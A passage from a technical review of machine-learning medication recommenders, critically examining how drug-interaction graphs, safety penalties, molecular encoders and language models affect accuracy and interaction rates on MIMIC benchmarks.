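The second part of the memory holds the patient's earlier stays. Each entry pairs the query from one stay with the drugs doctors prescribed during it. This part is empty during a patient's first stay.

GAMENet searches the memory in two ways. It compares the current query with every drug's memory vector, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. It also compares the current query with those from earlier stays and gives more weight to stays when the patient was in a similar condition. Suppose the toy patient received A and D at one earlier stay and B and D at another, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The retrieved prescription is then 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 1 for D. GAMENet multiplies each drug's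 memory vector by its value and adds up the results. A final layer uses the query and both search results to score each drug.

If the patient has only one earlier stay, that stay always gets a weight of 1, however much the patient's condition has changed. This happened at the second stay of the case-study patient with a brain tumour. GAMENet had missed the opioids (N02A) and a group of antibiotics (J01D) at the first stay, but recommended both at the second, when they were in its memory. Its 13 correct codes at the second stay were the same 13 that repeating the first prescription would have given, and it missed the only new one, the antipsychotics (N05A). It improved on copying only by recommending one unwanted code instead of two.

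### GAMENet's interaction rate

Shang and colleagues report that GAMENet reduced the interaction rate by 3.60% in relative terms, from 0.0777 for the actual prescriptions in the test set to 0.0749. LEAP had a much lower rate in the same test, 0.0532, but was less accurate than GAMENet.

A version of GAMENet "without DDI knowledge" had an interaction rate of 0.0853 and recommended 15.1 codes on average, compared with 14.0 for the full model. By the rough estimate used earlier, this version recommended 9.1 linked pairs per stay and the full model 6.8. Their Jaccard similarities were about the same, at 0.448 and 0.451. The graph's own contribution is unknown because GAMENet also has an interaction penalty, and the paper doesn't specify whether this version lacked the graph, the penalty or both. Chen, Li and colleagues later removed only the penalty. The Jaccard similarity fell from 0.516 to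 0.509 on MIMIC-III, but they didn't report the interaction rate.

Other teams have since tested GAMENet on MIMIC-III and found higher rates. One of these tests is in *CafeMed* (Ren, Ju and Lee, 2025), which presents a recommender that estimates how strongly each diagnosis and procedure influences the choice of drugs.

| Test of GAMENet | Interaction rate | Average number of drug codes |
|---|---|---|
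| Shang and colleagues | 0.0749 | 14.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.0864 | 27.2 |
| *DNMDR* | 0.0833 | 25.9 |
| Ren and colleagues | 0.0890 | 27.8 |

In Yang and colleagues' test, the doctors' rate was 0.0808, so GAMENet's was 7% higher than the doctors' instead of 3.6% lower, as in Shang and colleagues' test. Shang and colleagues used only drugs ordered in the first 24 hours and had 145 codes instead of 131, which may explain part of the change. These differences don't explain why GAMENet's lists were so much longer than those of other models trained on the same data, such as SafeDrug's, which averaged 19.9 codes.

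### How past prescriptions can raise the rate

Yang and colleagues attribute GAMENet's high interaction rate to its reliance on past drug combinations, in which about 8% of drug pairs interact. This is plausible because message passing on the co-prescription graph gives similar vectors to drugs that doctors often combine. A query that matches one of these drugs therefore tends to match the others, including those that interact with it. The past prescriptions that GAMENet retrieves also contain interactions.

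Copying alone, though, would give an interaction rate close to the doctors'. When Shang and colleagues repeated each patient's previous prescription, the rate was 0.0791, only 1.8% above that of the actual prescriptions. Merging prescriptions can push it higher. The toy patient was prescribed A and D at one earlier stay and B and D at the other, and neither pair interacts. If the model recommends everything it retrieves, the list is A, B and D, and A interacts with B. A doctor may have replaced A with B for that reason. GAMENet's final layer can learn to avoid such mergers, but the model's long lists suggest that it often fails to.

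GAMENet's penalty should have counteracted this, but it probably fades too early. When a patient's interaction rate is above the target of 0.05, each training step uses either the prediction loss or the penalty, chosen at random. The probability of using the penalty is

exp(−(rate − target) ÷ temperature)

The temperature starts at 0.5, and the published algorithm multiplies it by 0.85 after every patient. For a patient with a rate of 0.08, the probability of applying the penalty is 94% at the start, 21% after 20 patients and practically zero after 40. The training set has more than 4,000 patients. If the software lowers the temperature only once per pass through the data, the penalty still fades about halfway through the 40 passes. The formula also makes the penalty less likely for patients with higher rates, when a safety measure should make it more likely.

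Ren and colleagues blame GAMENet's high rate on excessive recommendations "without safety considerations". This describes the result fairly but overlooks the interaction graph and penalty in GAMENet's design. In the case study, GAMENet recommended drugs for the mouth and teeth (A01A) together with antiepileptics (N03A) at both stays, although its interaction graph links them because of allergic bronchitis. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the trade-off between effectiveness and safety. They credit GAMENet with avoiding a link between lipid-lowering drugs and painkillers, but that link represents myoma, a benign muscle tumour that is hardly an urgent concern in intensive care.

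### Carmen's objection to message passing

Message passing makes linked points more alike. That suits a social network, where friends tend to have similar interests. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that it's wrong for an interaction graph, where a link means that two drugs shouldn't be prescribed together.

The paper's example is digoxin, a heart drug. According to the paper, it interacts with oestrogens, raising the risk of breast and uterine cancer, and with thyroid preparations, which can weaken the response to digoxin. Ordinary message passing would make the representations of oestrogens and thyroid preparations more alike because they share a neighbour, as if they interacted too. The paper calls that combination harmless, which is too strong, since oral oestrogens can increase the dose of thyroid hormone that some patients need. The general point still holds for the toy patient, whose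 drug A interacts with both B and C, which don't interact with each other.

Subtracting the interaction vectors doesn't solve the problem in GAMENet. Message passing makes these vectors similar for interacting drugs, so GAMENet subtracts similar numbers from both. For example, if two drugs have the values 2 and 5 in the co-prescription part and 1 each in the interaction part, they end up at 1 and 4 (with β = 1), as far apart as before. Training can also reverse the sign of the whole interaction part, which turns the subtraction into an addition.

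Chen, Li and colleagues' model, Carmen, puts the minus sign into the message passing itself:

new vector = γ × own vector − neighbours' message

The message is a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors, and the researchers choose the value of γ. The table shows one round for the toy drugs, with one number per drug, equal weights and γ set to 1. For ordinary message passing, each drug moves halfway towards the average of its neighbours.

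| | Start | Ordinary message passing | Carmen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.75 | −1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from A to B (interact) | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Distance from A to C (interact) | 2 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Distance from B to C (don't interact) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Carmen's rule separates the interacting drugs and leaves B and C where they were in relation to each other.

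### What the proof shows

The paper gives a proof that the rule drives the drugs' vectors apart in a simplified version where γ is 1, the weights depend only on the number of links, and there are no trained layers. Each round then multiplies the vectors by the same matrix. Some patterns of differences between drugs grow with every round and others shrink, and after enough rounds the growing ones dominate. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that any two drugs will eventually be further apart than at the start.

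This isn't true of every pair. B and C both subtract the same message from A, so the distance between them never changes. This exception is harmless because B and C don't interact. The bigger weakness is that the statement doesn't distinguish linked drugs from unlinked ones. If P interacts only with Q, and R only with S, repeated rounds will usually also push P away from R, even though they don't interact. The paper adds that linked drugs separate first, but the proof doesn't establish this.

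Two drugs can end up on the same list even if their vectors are far apart. Carmen normalises the patient's and drugs' vectors before comparing them, so only direction matters, and any distance that comes from a difference in length is lost. Two drugs whose vectors are at right angles can also both match a patient whose vector lies between them. The proof therefore doesn't show that Carmen will avoid recommending interacting drugs together, which only experiments can test.

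### Carmen's results

Chen, Li and colleagues compared four ways of handling interactions in otherwise similar models. The table gives the Jaccard similarity, averaged over five runs.

| Version of Carmen | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction data | 0.5313 | 0.5027 |
| Ordinary message passing | 0.5315 | 0.5033 |
| SafeDrug's penalty | 0.5323 | 0.5049 |
| Carmen's rule | 0.5267 | 0.5006 |

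Carmen's rule was the only one to reduce accuracy, by about half a percentage point on MIMIC-III and less on MIMIC-IV. Chen, Li and colleagues accept this loss for the sake of safety, since some of the actual prescriptions contain interactions. The full model still beat GAMENet (0.5159 and 0.4784) and SafeDrug (0.5035 and 0.4857), but the gain came from other parts of its design.

It's much less clear how much safety was gained in return for the lost accuracy. The safety test described earlier found a difference of only about one interacting pair per run, although the version with SafeDrug's penalty recommended three such pairs in one run. The paper doesn't give the ordinary interaction rate for any version. In Chok and colleagues' comparison, Carmen's ordinary rate was higher than GAMENet's on both datasets, even though Carmen's graph is better reasoned and its paper criticised GAMENet.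 The two models also differ in many other ways.

The comparison with ordinary message passing is also uneven, because the experiment changed the number of rounds along with the sign. Carmen used nine rounds of its own rule but only two of the ordinary kind, since too many ordinary rounds make all the drugs' vectors nearly identical. This is a sensible way to get the best out of each method, but it leaves the effect of the sign unisolated.

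### What the graphs add in newer models

*DNMDR* (2025) uses both of GAMENet's graphs, but lets the model learn how much weight to give each neighbour. It also adds the two resulting vectors, with a trained weight on the interaction vector, instead of subtracting one from the other. Researchers usually measure a component's value by ablation, which means removing it and testing the model again. Removing both graphs lowered the Jaccard similarity on MIMIC-III from 0.524 to 0.518 and raised the interaction rate from 0.0606 to 0.0638. By the rough estimate, the lists then contained 12.0 linked pairs per stay instead of 11.0.

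This is a real but small benefit, and it's hard to tell where it came from. The paper doesn't test the two graphs separately. The model also reads past prescriptions through the vectors that the graphs produce, so removing the graphs may have disrupted that step too. Increasing the length of the vectors from 64 to 256 numbers improved the Jaccard similarity by 0.007, slightly more than the two graphs together did. Removing a network that represents the patient's visits lowered the interaction rate by 0.001, about a third of the graphs' effect, even though that network contains no interaction data.

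In GraphDiffMed (2026), Saxena and Shibata instead use the interaction graph when weighting each of a patient's earlier stays by its relevance to the current one. Before calculating these weights, the model adds a bias of 0.1 times the share of interacting pairs between the drugs of the earlier stay and those of the current one. Saxena and Shibata tested this with four sets of inputs.

| Inputs added to diagnoses, procedures and drugs | Jaccard without bias | Jaccard with bias | Interaction rate without bias | Interaction rate with bias |
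|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5573 | 0.5569 | 0.0717 | 0.0716 |
| Laboratory results | 0.5560 | 0.5571 | 0.0716 | 0.0717 |
| Age and gender | 0.5577 | 0.5577 | 0.0724 | 0.0718 |
| All of these | 0.5579 | 0.5576 | 0.0724 | 0.0724 |

Saxena and Shibata emphasise the version with age and gender, where the rate fell by 0.0006. But the standard deviation between runs was 0.0010 with the bias and 0.0024 without it, so the drop is probably noise.

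The bias can have only a small effect. Even if every pair of drugs interacted for one earlier stay and none did for another, it would change the ratio of the two stays' weights by only about 11%. If 15% of pairs interacted for one stay and 5% for the other, which is more realistic, the change would be 1%. The bias also gives more weight to the stay with more interactions, and it can't single out a particular pair of drugs, as Saxena and Shibata acknowledge. The experiment shows that this bias is nearly useless, but it doesn't test the graph as a whole, because all four versions without the bias kept the training penalty and still used the interaction graph to build the drugs' vectors.

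EviDrug (2026) has no drug graph inside the model and uses interaction data only in its training penalty. In Li, Pan and Qi's tests, it had a higher Jaccard similarity and a lower interaction rate than GAMENet on all three datasets. On MIMIC-IV, its similarity was 0.499 against GAMENet's 0.419, and its interaction rate was 0.0522 against 0.0684. A recommender can evidently do well without a drug graph, but these results don't prove that graphs are harmful, because EviDrug is much newer and has many other improvements.

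EviDrug has a component that learns from prescriptions how each drug's score should depend on the other candidates, much as a co-prescription graph would. Before the penalty stage, removing this component lowered the interaction rate slightly on all three datasets, for example from 0.0595 to 0.0582 on MIMIC-IV, and changed the Jaccard similarity by 0.002 or less. This fits the idea that a model that learns which drugs doctors combine also learns the interactions in those combinations.

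Li, Pan and Qi saw the opposite effect when they removed the patient's own history at the same stage. The interaction rate rose on all three datasets, from 0.1170 to 0.1348 on NWICU, and the Jaccard similarity on NWICU fell by almost 0.10. Using past prescriptions therefore doesn't have to raise the interaction rate, and GAMENet's problem may lie more in how it uses them than in using them at all.

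## Molecular graphs of drugs

A molecular graph describes a single drug, with atoms as points and chemical bonds as links, whereas the graphs in the previous section link drugs to one another. Researchers add molecular graphs to recommenders because they expect a drug's structure to indicate which patients it helps and which other drugs it interacts harmfully with. *MoleRec* (2023) makes this case most fully, arguing that a drug's effects usually come from a few fragments of its molecule and that interactions between drugs are interactions between their fragments.

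The first claim is a basic assumption of drug design, but the second needs qualification. *MoleRec* describes interactions as adverse chemical reactions among the recommended drugs, but drugs seldom react with each other. Usually one drug changes how the body breaks down the other, or their effects on the body combine. Structure matters in both cases because it determines which enzymes and receptors a drug binds to, but a molecular graph doesn't include those proteins. For example, warfarin and aspirin have very different structures, and nothing in their graphs alone indicates that taking them together can cause bleeding.

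Molecular structure can also add little on the standard recommender benchmarks, because a drug's structure is the same for every patient and nearly all of the 131 drug codes appear many times in the training data. A model can therefore learn from prescriptions alone which patients get each code. Structure should help most with rare or new drugs. In Jin and colleagues' comparison of interaction predictors, CASTER, which works from molecular fragments, handled unfamiliar drugs best. But the recommender benchmarks don't withhold any drugs from training, so they don't test this advantage.

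### SafeDrug's whole-molecule encoder

SafeDrug summarises the patient's diagnoses and procedures in a vector of 64 numbers and compares it with the drugs in two ways. The first uses whole molecules and starts by giving each type of atom a vector, which training adjusts. Yang and colleagues leave out other properties, such as the atom's mass and chirality (the handedness of its arrangement), because they consider the connections between atoms more important.

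In each round of message passing, a small neural network turns the vectors of an atom's neighbours into messages. The encoder adds up these messages and averages the total with the atom's own vector. After two rounds, it averages the vectors of all the atoms to get one vector for the drug.

Ethanol and dimethyl ether, a propellant gas, show why the bonds matter. Both have two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, but bonded in a different order. This simplified example leaves out hydrogen and gives each atom one number (1 for carbon, 4 for oxygen). The message an atom receives from a neighbour is that neighbour's number.

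| | Ethanol (C–C–O) | Dimethyl ether (C–O–C) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 4 | 1, 4, 1 |
| After one round | 1, 3, 2.5 | 2.5, 3, 2.5 |
| After two rounds | 2, 3.25, 2.75 | 2.75, 4, 2.75 |
| Average | 2.67 | 3.17 |

The averages are equal at the start and differ after two rounds. By then, each atom's number depends on atoms up to two bonds away, so the drug's vector mainly describes which small groups of atoms the molecule contains.

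SafeDrug then calculates how well each drug's vector matches the patient's. Another layer adjusts the 131 results together and rescales them, so that some are positive and others negative.

### Fragments and the mask

Yang and colleagues add a second encoder because drugs with very similar structures can differ in their interactions and other effects. They use BRICS, a standard chemical method, to cut each molecule at bonds that chemists could plausibly form when making it. This produces 491 different fragments in total.

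The fragment encoder first turns the patient's vector into 491 numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how important each fragment is to the patient. A drug's result is a weighted sum of these numbers. A mask, a table of 1s and 0s, sets the weight to zero for every fragment the drug doesn't contain. Training determines the remaining weights.

Suppose that drugs A and B of the toy patient, which interact, share one fragment, and each has one of its own.

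| Fragment | Importance for the patient | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 (masked) |
| In both | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Only in B | 0.1 | 0 (masked) | 0.5 |

A gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and B gets 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45. If the shared fragment became more important, B's result would rise and A's would fall. The mask might therefore help the system avoid recommending interacting drugs together.

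The mask reduces this layer from about 64,000 weights (491 × 131) to about 900, because the average drug code contains only 6.84 fragments. The average fragment occurs in 1.82 codes. Since a few common fragments must occur in many codes, a large share of the others probably occur in only one. A fragment that occurs in only one code doesn't help the model recognize similar drugs, and the model could do as well with an arbitrary label for that drug.

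Finally, SafeDrug multiplies each drug's two results and converts the product into a score between 0 and 1. The threshold for recommending a drug is 0.5, which corresponds to a product of zero, so the model recommends any drug whose two results have the same sign, even if both are negative.

### What SafeDrug's ablations support

Yang and colleagues tested each encoder alone on MIMIC-III. The last column uses the same rough estimate as before.

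| Version | Jaccard similarity | Interaction rate | Average number of drug codes | Estimated linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both encoders | 0.5213 | 0.0589 | 19.9 | 11.1 |
| Fragments alone | 0.5166 | 0.0580 | 18.7 | 9.6 |
| Whole molecules alone | 0.4862 | 0.0606 | 19.1 | 10.4 |

They conclude that both encoders help with prediction. But the whole-molecule encoder doesn't help much. Alone, it does no better than logistic regression, which had a Jaccard similarity of 0.4865 without using drug structure. Adding it to the fragment encoder raises the similarity by 0.0047 and the interaction rate slightly.

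The table gives little evidence on whether molecular structure makes the lists safer, because the interaction penalty was active in all three versions. Its target was 0.06, and all three interaction rates are within 0.002 of that. Yang and colleagues don't report a version with the encoders but no penalty, or one with the penalty but no molecular data.

Removing the mask comes closer to testing the chemistry, because the 491 "fragments" no longer correspond to anything in the molecules. The interaction rate rose noticeably, from 0.0589 to 0.0652, but stayed far below the doctors' 0.0808, so the model without the mask kept about 70% of the reduction. Yang and colleagues credit the penalty for this. Removing the mask also gave the layer about 70 times as many weights, which could have raised the rate for reasons unrelated to chemistry. Testing a random mask with the same number of links would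 have separated the two explanations.

Yang and colleagues also calculated the cosine similarity between the weights for each pair of drugs. It is positive if the weights tend to agree and negative if they tend to oppose each other. With the mask, the average was −0.0030 for interacting pairs and 0.0021 for all pairs. Without it, the averages were 0.0036 and 0.0017. They infer that the mask makes the model less likely to recommend interacting drugs together.

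These numbers are tiny, partly because two drugs with no common fragment always have a similarity of zero. The mask can oppose two drugs only if they share a fragment, and sharing a fragment has no obvious connection with whether they interact. The inference also leaves out the final multiplication. Even if the fragment results for two drugs have opposite signs, the model recommends both when each drug's whole-molecule result has the same sign as its fragment result.

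A comparison in *DNMDR* gives another reason to doubt that SafeDrug's results depend on molecular data. MICRON, a 2021 model that predicts how a prescription changes from one stay to the next, uses no molecular data but performed almost the same as SafeDrug. Its Jaccard similarity was 0.5174 and its interaction rate was 0.0621, compared with 0.5161 and 0.0617 for SafeDrug.

### How MoleRec weights fragments

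SafeDrug represents a fragment's importance to the patient as a single number that goes into a sum. *MoleRec* gives each fragment its own vector and builds the drug's vector from these in four steps.

1. An attention layer updates each fragment's vector using those of all the other fragments. This is meant to capture how fragments act together.
2. A neural network gives each fragment a relevance between 0 and 1 for the current patient.
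3. For each drug, the model compares the vector of the whole molecule with those of its fragments and gives the fragments weights that add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each fragment's vector by its relevance and its weight, and adds up the results to get the drug's vector. A final network turns this vector into a score.

A drug might have two fragments with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For a patient with relevances of 0.9 and 0.2, the fragments count for 0.63 and 0.06, so the first dominates. For a patient with relevances of 0.1 and 0.8, they count for 0.07 and 0.24, so the second dominates. The same drug therefore has a different vector for each patient. This makes sense for a drug with several uses, but a fragment with a high relevance isn't necessarily the part of the molecule that treats the illness. The model learns relevance from prescriptions, so it would also assign a high relevance to a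 fragment that just happens to be common in the drugs prescribed for that illness.

*MoleRec* suggests that modelling interactions among fragments should make the recommendations safer. But the model's first step uses all the fragments in the database and gives the same result for every patient, whichever drugs it recommends. The model then scores each drug separately. As with SafeDrug, only the training penalty acts on particular pairs of interacting drugs.

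Mu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared MoleRec with SafeDrug in *Medication Recommendation via Dual Molecular Modalities and Multi-Step Enhancement*. On MIMIC-III, MoleRec was more accurate, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.529 against 0.515, but it had a higher interaction rate, at 0.0726 against 0.0655. Its lists were also longer, so it recommended an estimated 16.8 linked pairs per stay, compared with 11.7 for SafeDrug. MoleRec also had the higher interaction rate on MIMIC-IV. The models adjust their penalties differently, so the fragments may not be the cause, but there is no sign of the expected gain in safety.

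Later work also matches fragments to patients. SubRec, the model in *Integrating Drug Substructures and Longitudinal Electronic Health Records for Personalized Drug Recommendation*, is designed to extract only the core fragments most relevant to the patient's condition.

### Similar molecules with different effects

Testosterone, the main male sex hormone, and estradiol, the main female one, are a well-known example of similar molecules with different uses. Their graphs differ by a single carbon atom if we ignore hydrogen atoms and bond types. Chen, Li and colleagues warn that ordinary message passing would give the two drugs almost identical vectors, and a recommender might then suggest one in place of the other.

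Stereoisomers are even harder to tell apart because they have the same atoms and bonds and differ only in their arrangement in space. Some are mirror images of each other, such as dextromethorphan, a cough medicine, and levomethorphan, a strong opioid. Quinine, which treats malaria, and quinidine, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, are also stereoisomers. If the graphs leave out chirality, both drugs in each pair have the same graph, and more rounds of message passing can't separate them.

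Whether a model can distinguish two drugs whose structures look identical depends on its other components. SafeDrug's fragment encoder has separate weights for each drug, so it can learn from prescriptions to treat two drugs differently even if their structures look identical. In MoleRec, as the paper describes it, the same final network scores every drug from its structural vector, so two drugs with the same graph and fragments would always get the same score.

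Chen, Li and colleagues add information about how doctors use each drug. Carmen counts how often each drug occurs with each diagnosis, procedure and other drug in the training data. It turns these counts into a vector that strengthens or weakens parts of the messages between atoms. Testosterone and estradiol then get different vectors because different patients take them. This should work, but the distinction comes from the prescriptions, which a model can learn from without a molecular graph. *Natural Language-Assisted Multi-modal Medication Recommendation* (2025) points to another source, the written descriptions of drug molecules in public databases such as PubChem. A sentence about what each hormone does distinguishes testosterone from estradiol much more clearly than a difference of one carbon atom does.

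SafeDrug recommends level 3 codes, so Yang and colleagues average the whole-molecule vectors of the drugs under each code and pool their fragments. B01A, for example, includes warfarin, a small molecule, and heparin, a long chain of sugars, and their average describes neither. The average can still identify the code, but it loses much of the chemistry that was supposed to explain the code's effects and interactions, and a better encoder can't fix this.

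### Three-dimensional structure

Mu and colleagues argue that flat graphs cause confusion because real molecules have a three-dimensional shape. Their model, BiMoRec, has one encoder for the flat graph and another for the positions of the atoms. Before the model learns to recommend drugs, its encoders learn to give similar vectors to the same molecule and dissimilar ones to different molecules. The recommender then uses these encoders, which have, in principle, learned something about shape from the flat graph.

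Without this preliminary training, the Jaccard similarity fell from 0.5422 to 0.5356 on MIMIC-III and from 0.4917 to 0.4832 on MIMIC-IV. The interaction rate fell slightly on MIMIC-III, from 0.0707 to 0.0697, and rose slightly on MIMIC-IV. The training improves accuracy a little, but it isn't clear that shape is the reason. The training pushes the vectors of different molecules apart, which would make the drugs easier to distinguish whatever the second encoder contained. Mu and colleagues could have checked this by training on two versions of the flat graph.

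The paper's main example doesn't need a third dimension either. It compares atropine with ipratropium, which has an extra group of carbon atoms and a permanent electric charge. Both features are visible in a flat drawing. The charge keeps most of the drug out of the brain, and doctors give it by inhaler for lung disease. (The paper also says that atropine treats depression, which is wrong.)

According to the formulas Mu and colleagues give, BiMoRec's three-dimensional encoder can't distinguish two exact mirror images using atom positions alone, although they say that three-dimensional structure can separate mirror images. The encoder's final output depends on the positions only through the lengths of vectors, which reflection doesn't change. BiMoRec does have another input that marks the difference, since the atom features in its flat graph include chirality.

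*MMM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses quantum chemistry to calculate a three-dimensional map of where electron pairs are concentrated in each of 250 drugs. It cuts each map into slices 0.25 ångströms apart and converts the slices into a vector with a ready-made image-recognition network. This replaces SafeDrug's whole-molecule encoder but keeps the fragment encoder. The calculations took about 30 hours, but each drug needs them only once.

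Kwon and colleagues report an interaction rate of 0.0673 for MMM, 0.0742 for SafeDrug and 0.0760 for MoleRec, compared with 0.3325 for RETAIN. They suggest that molecular encoders contribute to the lower rates. But the first three models also have an interaction penalty, which RETAIN lacks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the encoders from that of the penalty. When Kwon and colleagues removed the electron maps from MMM, the interaction rate fell further, to 0.0610, but the Jaccard similarity also fell, from 0.761 to 0.718, and the average list grew from 12.5 to 15.2 drugs. By the usual estimate, the model without the maps recommended more interacting pairs (6.6 against 4.9) despite its lower rate. The maps seem to make the lists shorter and more accurate without making the drugs on them more compatible.

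The paper's case study shows that a list with a low interaction rate can still contain risky combinations. The patient had severe obesity, high blood pressure, osteoarthritis and a haemorrhage. The doctors had prescribed warfarin with argatroban, another anticoagulant, a combination that MMM avoided. But MMM's list included three opioids that can each slow breathing (morphine, hydromorphone and oxycodone), as well as clopidogrel, which makes bleeding more likely. Kwon and colleagues write that MMM avoided all major high-risk interactions and preserved effectiveness, though only two of its 12 drugs were among the eight that the doctors ordered. Doctors sometimes use several opioids during a stay, usually one after another, and the model may have learned to combine them from records that merge those drugs into one list. The accuracy scores don't penalise this combination, because Kwon and colleagues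 convert drugs to level 3 codes before calculating the scores, and all three opioids share the code N02A.

### Models that use the drug hierarchy

HADRec, a 2026 model by Wang, Ling and colleagues, combines molecular data with the ATC classification. One language model summarises the patient's history, and another, ChemBERTa, produces a vector for each drug from its structure, written as a line of text. HADRec averages the drug vectors, giving more weight to drugs that match the patient, and adds the result to the patient's summary. It then predicts ATC codes in four stages, from broad groups to narrow ones.

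Predicting "heart drugs" before "beta blockers" is a reasonable way for HADRec to share information between related drugs, but its four stages aren't the official ATC levels. Wang, Ling and colleagues shorten the codes one character at a time, so A01A belongs to A01, then A0, then A. The ATC system has no A0 or A1, and HADRec's A1 groups diabetes drugs (A10) with vitamins (A11) only because both codes begin with those two characters.

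The training loss includes a term meant to keep the stages consistent, for example by stopping the model from predicting C09 (drugs such as ACE inhibitors) unless it has also predicted C. The printed formula can't do this, because it uses the average probability of all the groups at the stage above, regardless of which group was likely. The hierarchy and this term together raised the Jaccard similarity from 0.5405 to 0.5517, but the gain may come more from the extra training targets than from the hierarchy's medical logic.

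HADRec also offers a rough test of whether molecular structure limits drug interactions without a penalty in the loss function. According to the paper, interaction data discourage risky recommendations, but the published loss function has no term that does this. HADRec's interaction rate was 0.0774 on MIMIC-III, well above SafeDrug's 0.0589. On MIMIC-IV, it was 0.0873, the highest of the 12 models tested, although it varied a lot between runs. If the published loss function is complete, molecular data alone did little to prevent interactions.

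### Adding and removing molecular data

Several teams have tested their models with and without some of the molecular data. All of these results are for MIMIC-III.

| Model | Molecular data added | Jaccard without | Jaccard with | Interaction rate without | Interaction rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrug | whole-molecule encoder | 0.5166 | 0.5213 | 0.0580 | 0.0589 |
| *DNMDR* | molecular graphs | 0.5210 | 0.5241 | 0.0604 | 0.0606 |
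| BiMoRec | three-dimensional training | 0.5356 | 0.5422 | 0.0697 | 0.0707 |
| MMM | electron maps | 0.7182 | 0.7608 | 0.0610 | 0.0673 |
| HADRec | ChemBERTa vectors | 0.5450 | 0.5517 | not reported | not reported |

Accuracy improved in every case, usually by less than 0.01. The interaction rate rose in all four models for which it was reported, though the change in *DNMDR* is too small to be meaningful. Fragments look better, since adding the fragment encoder lowered the rate from 0.0606 to 0.0589 in SafeDrug and from 0.0776 to 0.0673 in MMM. But this encoder also gives each drug its own set of weights, which may make it easier for the penalty to lower the scores of particular drugs.

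Even the gains in accuracy may not come from chemistry, because any vector that differs between drugs gives the model another way to tell them apart. A better test would shuffle the structures among the drugs, for example giving heparin the structure of ibuprofen, and then retrain the model. If the results stayed the same, the structures would be working only as labels. HADRec's ablation comes closest to this test, because it includes a version without the molecular vectors or the hierarchy. Adding the molecular vectors to that version raised the Jaccard similarity from 0.5397 to 0.5405, an increase of a tenth of the standard deviation between runs.

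### Active ingredients

Fan, Li and Zhu argue in their unfinished draft that drug codes are the wrong unit for modeling interactions, because interactions occur between active ingredients. A code can cover ingredients with very different risks, and two codes can look unrelated even though they cover products whose ingredients interact.

A drug's class can hide one of its ingredients, most clearly in combination tablets. A tablet of oxycodone with paracetamol is classed under N02A, the opioids. If the patient also takes plain paracetamol (N02B), the total dose may be too high. Taking paracetamol regularly can also strengthen the effect of warfarin. A model given only the class "opioid" can't identify either problem.

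Fan, Li and Zhu use RxNorm, a US drug vocabulary, to look up each product's ingredients and build a graph of interactions between ingredients. For training, they convert this graph back to level 3 codes. They acknowledge that this loses information. It also brings back the problem that one interacting pair of ingredients makes two whole groups count as interacting. The model still outputs codes, so if it recommends N02A, nobody can check the ingredients until a doctor has chosen a product.

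## Language models that propose the drug list

A language model can recommend drugs using a patient's clinical notes, which older recommenders leave out. It has also learned some pharmacology from its general training. But early language models prescribed badly without further training.

### Over-prescribing by untuned models

In *Addressing Overprescribing Challenges*, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on MIMIC-III without training them for the task. The newest was LLaMA-3, from April 2024, and the version of GPT-4 dated from June 2023. Doctors had prescribed an average of 22.9 of the 151 possible drugs.

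| Model | Drugs recommended | Jaccard similarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, untuned | 150.9 | 0.166 | 0.281 |
| GPT-4, untuned | 85.8 | 0.220 | 0.354 |
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 54.5 | 0.211 | 0.340 |
| Logistic regression | 16.7 | 0.340 | 0.493 |
| RAREMed (2024), uses codes only | 23.5 | 0.419 | 0.579 |
| LAMO | 23.7 | 0.470 | 0.629 |

LLaMA-3 recommended nearly every drug to every patient. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the eight models and found 82% of the prescribed drugs, but fewer than a quarter of its recommendations were correct. Its lists would also contain many interactions. A list of 86 drugs has 3,655 pairs, compared with 253 for a list of 23. If interactions were as common among those 3,655 pairs as they are in FLAME's interaction graph, which also covers 151 drugs, about 460 of the pairs would interact.

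Part of the excess may come from judging drugs one at a time. If a patient has an infection that any of five antibiotics would treat, a model can reasonably approve each one and still produce a list with too many antibiotics.

Zhao and colleagues corrected the over-prescribing by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. Their recommender, LAMO, starts from LLaMA-2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. For each drug, LAMO takes a description of the patient and outputs yes or no, and it is trained to match the actual prescription. To save computation, they left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each drug. LAMO still beat the older recommenders when groups of drugs shared five or ten adapters.

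LAMO's lists are almost exactly as long as the doctors', but so are those of RAREMed, which isn't a language model. Training on actual prescriptions seems to be enough to stop over-prescribing, so LAMO's advantage is its accuracy.

### What the notes contribute

LAMO gets its notes from discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of the stay. A summary may therefore name the drugs the model has to predict. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to extract the history of the present illness, past illnesses, allergies and the drugs the patient was taking on admission. They extracted the discharge drugs separately to keep them out of the input. This reduces the leak of answers into the input, but LAMO also receives the diagnosis codes that staff assign after discharge.

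The list of drugs a patient was taking on admission helped accuracy most. Without notes or records of earlier stays, LAMO never correctly recommended certain drugs, many of them psychiatric, such as antidepressants. Hospitals often don't code a patient's depression during a stay for something else, so this list may be the only sign of it. Doctors use the list too, and it is reasonable for the model to use it. But the list also makes part of the task easy, much as repeating the last prescription does.

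Removing the allergy information hardly changed LAMO's accuracy, probably because most patients' allergy fields were blank. A recommender could therefore ignore allergies and lose almost no accuracy on this benchmark.

### How FLAME builds a list

LAMO evaluates each drug separately and uses no interaction data. FLAME, by Fan and colleagues, adds a second step that evaluates the whole list. It starts from a language model already trained on medical text.

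1. A classifier answers yes or no for each of the 151 drugs. On average, it approves 20.8.
2. A second model, which starts as a copy of the classifier, reads the patient's description and this list. One prompt asks which drugs to add, and another asks which to remove.
3. FLAME makes both sets of changes, about two per patient.

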